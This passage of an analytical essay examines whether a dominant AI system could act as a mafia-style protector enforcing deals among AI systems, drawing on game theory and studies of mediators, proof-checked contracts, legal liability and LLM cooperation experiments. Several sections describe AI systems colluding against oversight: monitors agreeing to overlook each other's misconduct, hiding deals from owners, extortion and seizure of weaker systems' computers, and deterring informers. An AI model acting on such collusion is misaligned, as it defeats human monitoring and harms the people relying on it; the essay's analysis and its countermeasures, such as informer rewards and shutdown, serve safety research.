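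If the fees grew with the bribes, the limit would rise too, and the protector might stay honest. Leskelä gives a reason to doubt this. When AI systems compete to expand, higher stakes also make it possible for one to eliminate the others, so each should expect fewer future dealings. A protector that expects the competition to end soon has little reason to care about its reputation.

Clients also could not count on an AI system to keep its word out of honour, because an AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake, according to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the same online supplement. This argument concerns a bargain between humans and a young AI that could later become far stronger, but weaker AI systems would face the same risk with a protector whose power is growing. Dixit's guarantor does not need a sense of honour to keep its word, as long as it has enough future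 income to lose.

Leskelä also thinks that AI systems may find it harder to make credible threats than credible promises to cooperate. If proving one's intentions requires a resource-intensive inspection, the target of extortion has good reason to refuse it. But when two parties hire a guarantor, each wants the other to believe that cheating will be punished, so both have a reason to help show that the guarantor's threat is real. This should favour genuine guarantees over extortion.

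The advantage disappears when the threat is simple. Leskelä makes an exception for automatic mechanisms, which suit destructive threats well but may be too crude to represent a complex contract. A dominant system might therefore convince others more easily that it will wreck their data unless they pay than that it will judge their disputes fairly. It may not need to offer any further proof of the threat if it has already wrecked someone's data.

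Weaker systems could defend themselves by committing never to give in to extortion, which Hammond and colleagues compare to refusing to negotiate with terrorists. If a system can prove that it will keep this commitment, a protector gains nothing by threatening it and is worse off if it carries out the threat. Addiopizzo's members did something similar when they publicly declared that they would not pay. But the commitment would have to allow payment for real services, and the system would have to tell a fee from extortion, which was already hard in Sicily.

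### Whether clients could leave

A single dominant system that can punish clients for leaving would lose no fees by cheating them, like a mafioso whose clients were trapped.

Several dominant systems might exist, each too strong for its clients but unable to defeat the others. Thompson considers a similar world in which humans live under one superintelligence and can move part of their production to the territory of another. The local superintelligence takes less than it could, because it would lose income if they moved that production. He acknowledges that the rivals might collude, which would trap the humans again.

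In some ways, an AI system could leave its protector more easily than a Sicilian farmer, who cannot take his land with him. Someone can copy a program to another data centre if it has space. But the program needs a computer to run on, and often the cooperation of the people who own it. The old protector can also still reach any copies left behind and, if the system cares about them, can in effect hold them hostage.

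Switching protectors also helps little if the danger does not depend on location. A Sicilian family's power weakened with distance, but a dominant AI system that attacks through computer networks might reach clients anywhere. Its rivals would have to actively defend the clients who switched to them, and the disputes between protectors that troubled Sicily could arise over every client.

### Why seizure may pay better than fees

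A protector strong enough to punish its clients may also be strong enough to take everything they have. Suppose a dominant system collects fees of 10 a period. It could also seize assets worth 200 on top of the current fee, but would then receive no further fees. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future fees are worth only 90, so the system seizes the assets. It would keep the clients only if they paid at least 22.2 a period or if its discount factor were at least about 0.95.

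The best reply is that the clients may be worth more as continuing producers. Thompson develops this argument for a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans and from which they cannot escape. He borrows the reasoning from Mancur Olson's account of bandits who settle in one place. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets each period by taking only a moderate share. It prefers the moderate share if

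*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

This is the honesty condition in another form. The dominant system gains *S* − *T* immediately from seizure and loses *T* − *s* in each later period. In the example, *S* is 210, *T* is 10 and *s* is 0. If the weaker systems produced enough to pay 30 a period instead of 10, and the gain from seizure were still 200, the dominant system would leave them alone, because it would lose future income worth 270. But if it could still get 10 a period after the seizure, it would lose only 20 a period, worth 180, and would seize the assets.

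Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient enough to hold back, because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. Those are reasons to expect it to value future income, but it also has to expect to be around to collect it. Its developer might shut it down or replace it, and a rival might destroy it. Even if it valued future income fully, a one in five chance of losing its position each period would lower its limit to 40 with fees of 10. A backup does not help if nobody runs it, or if it is restored after another system has taken over the clients.

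The argument is also weaker for AI clients than for the humans Thompson has in mind. A mafioso who took over a lemon grove still needed people to tend it, but a dominant AI system that seized a weaker system's computers could run copies of itself on them. Suppose the weaker system produces 40 a period and pays 30 of it to the protector, while a copy of the protector on the same computers would produce 60. The protector would earn more in every period after the seizure than before it (*T* − *s* is negative), so no amount of patience would make it hold back.

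Clients would be safer if they had something the protector could not take over. A weaker system might have access to a laboratory whose staff trust it, or knowledge that another system could not easily extract. Seizing its computers might also alert the people who own them. Such clients would have some bargaining power even if they could not defend themselves, but systems that were merely slower versions of the protector would have very little.

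Clients might also protect themselves by producing less. In another version of his model, Thompson gives the superintelligence only one chance to take from humans, so it has no future income to protect. Humans respond by producing only what they need to live on. The superintelligence can then steal very little, and it may do better to pay them in advance for later work. If it would get 10 from the later trade and 6 from ignoring them, it pays as long as the delayed 10 is worth at least 6 to it now.

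Weaker AI systems could try the same strategy, but each would prefer that the others made the sacrifice. The protector might also be able to reprogram a weaker system to keep working. In a brief discussion of enslavement, Thompson argues that a patient owner would still look after its slaves if that raised their output. This may give a dominant system a reason to keep weaker ones running, but that is hardly selling them a service.

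Thompson acknowledges that the humans taxed in his scenario get nothing in return. His argument therefore explains why a dominant system might spare its clients, but not why it would enforce their deals. It might do so if enforcement made them more productive. Suppose the clients produce 40 units a period when they cannot trust each other and 100 when someone enforces their agreements. A dominant system that takes half their output would earn 20 without enforcement and 50 with it, so it would enforce the agreements if this cost less than 30 a period.

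Clients would invest more if they knew in advance how much the dominant system would take. Thompson suggests that the system might therefore restrict itself, for instance by accepting a fixed limit on its share. He does not explain what would make it respect the limit later. No stronger system exists to punish it, so its clients would again have to rely on the value of their future payments to it.

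### What enforcement could mean for humans

A well-enforced agreement between AI systems could harm humans, as the millers' cartel in Palermo harmed the mills' customers. Hammond and colleagues point out that many methods of keeping AI safe rely on systems not cooperating with each other, for example when one checks another's work. The checking system could agree to overlook the other's misconduct in exchange for the same favour. If both would benefit from the agreement but either might break it, an enforcer could make them keep it.

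Such an enforcer would have no particular reason to protect human property as well. According to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, AI systems could respect each other's possessions while taking ours, much as people do not call a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. Gambetta's mafiosi similarly distinguished between clients and outsiders. The camorrista who helped a client sell a blind horse broke no promise to the buyer.

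AI systems can also collude without an enforcer. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in areas with two competing stations and by 9 per cent across all areas with competition. The stations could easily see and respond to one another's prices, so they did not need an outside enforcer to punish undercutting. An enforcer would matter more to a large group of systems whose dealings are hidden, where cheating is hard to notice and each system does better by leaving the punishment to others.

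People could try to break up such a group by rewarding members that inform on it, as competition authorities already do with firms. Idowu and colleagues report that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined other members 2.93 billion in total. The researchers propose similar rewards for AI agents, with the largest going to the first agent that reports, and suggest adding agents to find and report collusion.

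Suppose ten AI systems secretly cover up one another's failures, and each expects future benefits worth 45 from doing so. People offer a reward of 60 to the first system that provides proof. Each system then has a reason to report, and to do so before another does. Now suppose a protector threatens to impose a loss of 40 on any informer and has an even chance of identifying it. An informer would then expect to lose 65, the 45 in benefits plus 20 in expected punishment, so a system that expects the others to stay silent will also stay silent. People could counter the threat by raising the reward above 65 or making the informer harder to identify. If they could protect it completely, the original 60 would be enough.

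The reward has to be something the AI system wants, and the system has to believe that people will provide it. Developers could accidentally undermine the scheme if they replaced the informer with a new version and the reward went to nobody, or to a system that hadn't earned it. The protector could also give systems a reason to inform by punishing those that had stayed loyal. Buscetta talked after silence had failed to protect his family, and an AI system with nothing left to gain from silence would have a similar reason to inform.

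A protector might weaken an AI coalition even without informers. AI systems that learned to inspect one another's intentions would no longer need to pay for enforcement, so a protector that wanted to keep its income would have a reason to obstruct inspection, or to arrange a few betrayals that kept its clients suspicious. This could prevent them from forming a coalition that worked without it. If people shut the protector down, AI systems that had relied on it might also start cheating one another, as the Neapolitan hawkers cheated the growers once the camorristi were gone.

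The same distrust could also harm people. AI systems working for different companies have many legitimate reasons to cooperate, such as warning each other about a security flaw, and a protector that kept them suspicious of each other would interfere with that too. Shutting the protector down might also start a fight among its former clients over the resources it had controlled.

An AI system that dominates other AI systems may still be weaker than the people who run its computers. As long as they can switch it off, they can leave the whole coalition that depends on it without an enforcer, and the coalition's members know this. If people can no longer switch it off, they probably cannot protect a system that informs on it either.

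## Other ways to enforce deals between AI systems, and what experiments show

A protector cannot charge willing clients more than the next best way of securing their deals would cost. Suppose two AI systems would each gain 20 from swapping computing time for research results, and some other arrangement could secure the swap for 3 each. Neither would choose to pay a protector more than 3. If nothing else could secure the swap, the protector could charge each of them almost 20.

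One alternative is Leskelä's arbitrator, which would have to understand its clients' minds to read their intentions. Mediators, automatic payments, proof checkers and courts can all work without that understanding.

### A mediator that acts for its clients

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that follows a plan known in advance and makes decisions for any player who chooses to delegate to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mediators on language models in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each.

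Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and will defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player then earns the following:

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns a player less than defecting, and it earns more when the other player delegates too. The mediator only has to control the moves of players who delegate. It doesn't need threats or a record of who cheated in the past.

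The outcome depends on the mediator's plan, however. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, a player could refuse to delegate, defect and earn 3, leaving the delegator with 0. Even with a plan that prevents this, both players might defect because each expects the other to, and neither would gain by delegating alone.

A mediator could secure the swap by taking control of both deliveries and sending either both or neither. It would have more trouble enforcing a promise that covers months of behaviour. If two systems that check each other's work agreed to overlook failures, each would have to let the mediator write its reports. The mediator would also know about the plot. A mediator run by people would probably expose it, and one with its own interests could blackmail both parties.

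### Contracts with automatic payments

In the same literature, a contract moves money between the players according to what they do. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates receives 2 from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 2. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 but pays 2, leaving 1, while the cooperator ends up with 2. Cooperating now earns 1 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice, because a player gains 1 by defecting.

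The payment deters cheating much as a guarantor's penalty does, but the money goes to the victim. Someone still has to collect it. Muttoni and Zhao (2025), in *Agent TCP/IP*, propose collecting it with a blockchain, a shared record that no single user can rewrite. They work for the Story Foundation, whose blockchain their design uses. One agent asks another for data, and the seller proposes licence terms that a program can read. After any bargaining, the buyer accepts by creating a token that records the terms, and pays if they require it. The seller can deliver the data at the same moment, so neither side has to go first.

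A program can confirm that a file and a payment have arrived, but it usually cannot check whether the data are accurate, so a buyer could still pay for bad data. The program can collect a penalty only from money it can access, so the parties must deposit enough to cover it in advance.

A permanent record is dangerous for a secret deal because anyone who later learns to read it has proof. The parties could encrypt the terms, but the program must still detect whatever triggers the payment. If two systems promise not to report each other, one might break that promise in a private message to a human supervisor, which the program cannot detect.

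### A gate that checks each action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, try to prevent breaches instead of punishing them. Their example is a family whose AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agency's agent send the passport only to the consulate. The two sides agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt to rate the hotels.

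The agency's agent runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a fee of 300 euros. The agent can affect the outside world only through tools listed in the contract. The Airlock carries out each request to use a tool only if the agent supplies a correct mathematical proof that the action will comply with the contract, whatever the tool returns.

In the example, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 from the record. It then books the Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for 900 euros. An email later tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The agent also asks for its fee too early and gets nothing. Once it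 has made all the bookings and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the 300 euros without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass before the agent has finished, the family gets its money back.

This session illustrates the design and is not an experiment. But it shows an important difference from a protector, which has to be strong enough to punish its clients and capable enough to catch them. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program can control an agent far more capable than itself. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the terms hold even for a malicious agent. The parties have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the tools do. If a booking tool reports a reservation that the hotel never received, the family will have no room even though the proof is correct.

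A third party whom both sides trust can run the Airlock. The two sides can check which software is running before they sign, so they depend less on the operator's honesty than the cattle-breeder depended on Peppe's.

The gate cannot control what happens outside it. The agency could run another copy of its agent elsewhere, and the contract would not bind that copy. If the agent learns a secret and is allowed to pass it to the agency, the Airlock cannot stop the agency from using it a year later. The parties also have to state their terms precisely, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong.

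Two AI systems could in principle use an Airlock to enforce a deal they were hiding from their owners. They would need a computer that people did not monitor, and would have to leave an exact statement of their plot on it. A promise never to inform on each other would require every copy of both systems to stay behind the gate.

### Law that reaches agents through their owners

Courts can enforce some deals between AI agents by holding the companies behind them responsible, although the agents are generally not legal persons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

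Suppose a company gains 50 when its agent breaks a contract, and would have to pay 80 if it lost the resulting lawsuit. Leaving legal costs aside, the company has a reason to prevent the breach, by restricting or replacing the agent, if it thinks its chance of losing is above 62.5 per cent. An agent that pursues the company's interests should take the 80 into account. An agent with other aims has a reason to keep the contract only if it expects the company to find out and do something the agent wants to avoid.

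The injured party also has to know whom to sue. Existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to enter a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether someone validly authorized it to make the deal. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap" and add that courts answer such questions slowly and after the event. Agents can make a great many deals in the meantime. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including one on the AI company Hugging Face four months earlier.

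As a remedy, they propose a public registry that ties each agent to a person or company. Software would check an agent's actions against machine-readable legal rules in real time, and the responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority. This would speed up legal enforcement, but it would not cover unregistered agents.

The law is least useful for enforcing hidden deals. Owners cannot sue over an agreement they don't know about, and if they discovered that their agents were covering up each other's failures, they would want to end the arrangement. If agents from different companies fixed prices, courts would generally refuse to enforce the agreement, as they do with human cartels.

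### What would be left for a protector

A guarantor that punishes cheats can enforce a deal without controlling the actions the deal covers. If two AI systems have agreed not to report each other, the guarantor only has to discover that one of them broke the agreement and be able to harm that system. It could therefore enforce promises about behaviour anywhere, including promises too vague to express as a program or too dangerous to write down. Its customers might include AI systems that are conspiring against people.

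The same deals are hard for a protector to police, and it needs harsher penalties when it notices fewer breaches. A mediator or gate can prevent some breaches without having to detect them afterwards, so a protector would probably lose the work of enforcing most open, well-defined deals to these cheaper methods.

That assumes the dominant AI system lets its clients choose. It could attack the computer that runs an Airlock, or punish clients who use a mediator. Airlocks and mediators would limit its fees only if someone could defend them, most likely the people who control the data centres.

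### Four mechanisms tested on language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared how well language models cooperate with and without outside help. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They instructed every model to maximise its own points.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three games:

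- In the public goods game, three players each have 1 to keep or give away. The game multiplies the gifts by 1.5 and divides the result equally, so a player who gives 1 gets back only half of it.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns his own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2.
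- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. With mediators and contracts, the models proposed designs and voted on which to use. With repetition, they met the same partner again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

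Every combination of models played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The table gives their average payoffs. In the combined score, 0 stands for what players earn if everyone defects and 1 for what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If all defect* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
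| None | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 0.80 |
| *If all cooperate* | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games and earned less than the others as a result. Contracts and mediators worked best overall, though repetition worked better than either in the trust game.

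Repetition worked much less well when partners changed. Its combined score fell from 0.59 to 0.32 when models met strangers whose records they could see, and to 0.23 when those records were fuller. More information about strangers seems to have made cooperation rarer. With changing partners, the models even cooperated less with a player that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. This weakens the case that AI systems could manage with a service like that of Dixit's information seller, who only warns clients about cheats.

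The combined scores of the individual models also differed widely:

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record | Reputation, fuller records | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
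| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

A model can score above 1 under a contract because it may collect payments from partners that defect. GPT-4o did badly with mediators partly because it often failed to delegate. In some cases it identified delegating as its best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

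Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The average combined score rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediators or contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. The calculation reuses the results of the same games, so these changes come from replacing the models that earned less, not from any model learning to cooperate.

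The study shows how models respond to perfect enforcement, but it does not test whether they would hire a self-interested enforcer that might cheat them. Its mediator is free, has no interests of its own and always follows its published plan. Contract payments are equally reliable.

Such a test could use the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, where the mediator raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2 and so could charge each of them up to 1. If it charged 0.5, one player could offer it a bribe of almost 1 to defect on his behalf while cooperating on the other's, since this would raise his payoff from 2 to 3. If both clients would leave after a betrayal, the mediator would lose fees of 1 a round. Under the honesty condition for guarantors, it would be sure to refuse the bribe only if its discount factor were at least one half. Researchers could test whether models stop delegating when this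 condition fails.

### Whether language models pay to punish free-riders

Punishing a cheat usually costs the punisher something, and two other studies gave agents the chance to pay that cost.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents played public goods games, each with seven players and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the group. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give that member one.

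If all seven agents are in that group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens ends up with about 15.4 more than if it had contributed them all. The other six could remove this gain by spending one token each, because the free-rider would lose 18. But each would prefer that the others do the spending.

This experiment was based on an earlier one with people, who punished 1.66 times for every reward. All the language models rewarded more often than they punished. The ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.88 in a single run of o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, 0.06 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.00 for GPT-4o.

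However, a low ratio does not always mean that a model was unwilling to punish. Llama contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and neither it nor GPT-4o produced any free-riders, which the study defines as agents that contribute five tokens or fewer, so they had little to punish. The results for o1-preview are better evidence of unwillingness, because 51 per cent of its contributions were that low, yet its ratio was only 0.08. But that figure comes from a single run, and the agents could not punish free-riders who had chosen the other group.

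Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models built for reasoning generally contributed less than the others, while Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected whether or not they reasoned. The difference may come from the instructions as well as from the models, because Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no goal.

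Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied agents that harvest a shared resource, such as fish in a lake, and can punish one another at a loss to themselves. When the researchers switched off punishment partway through, cooperation quickly collapsed. But the agents in that test followed fixed rules and were not language models.

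In their tests with language models, groups that voted on a common harvesting rule but could not learn from more successful members lasted 27 rounds on average. Groups that could neither vote nor learn this way lasted 16. A shared rule seems to have helped, but agents in both conditions could punish, so the comparison does not measure what punishment added.

In both studies, agents punish others at their own expense and collect no fees. A protector would earn money from enforcement, so it would not have the same reason to leave the work to others. Its difficulty would be finding clients willing to submit to it. The public goods game offers a little evidence on this, because agents chose whether to join a group with sanctions. Llama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose that group at least 97 per cent of the time, while o1-mini chose it only 28 per cent of the time. But joining was free, and agents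 could be punished only by equals, whom they could punish in return.
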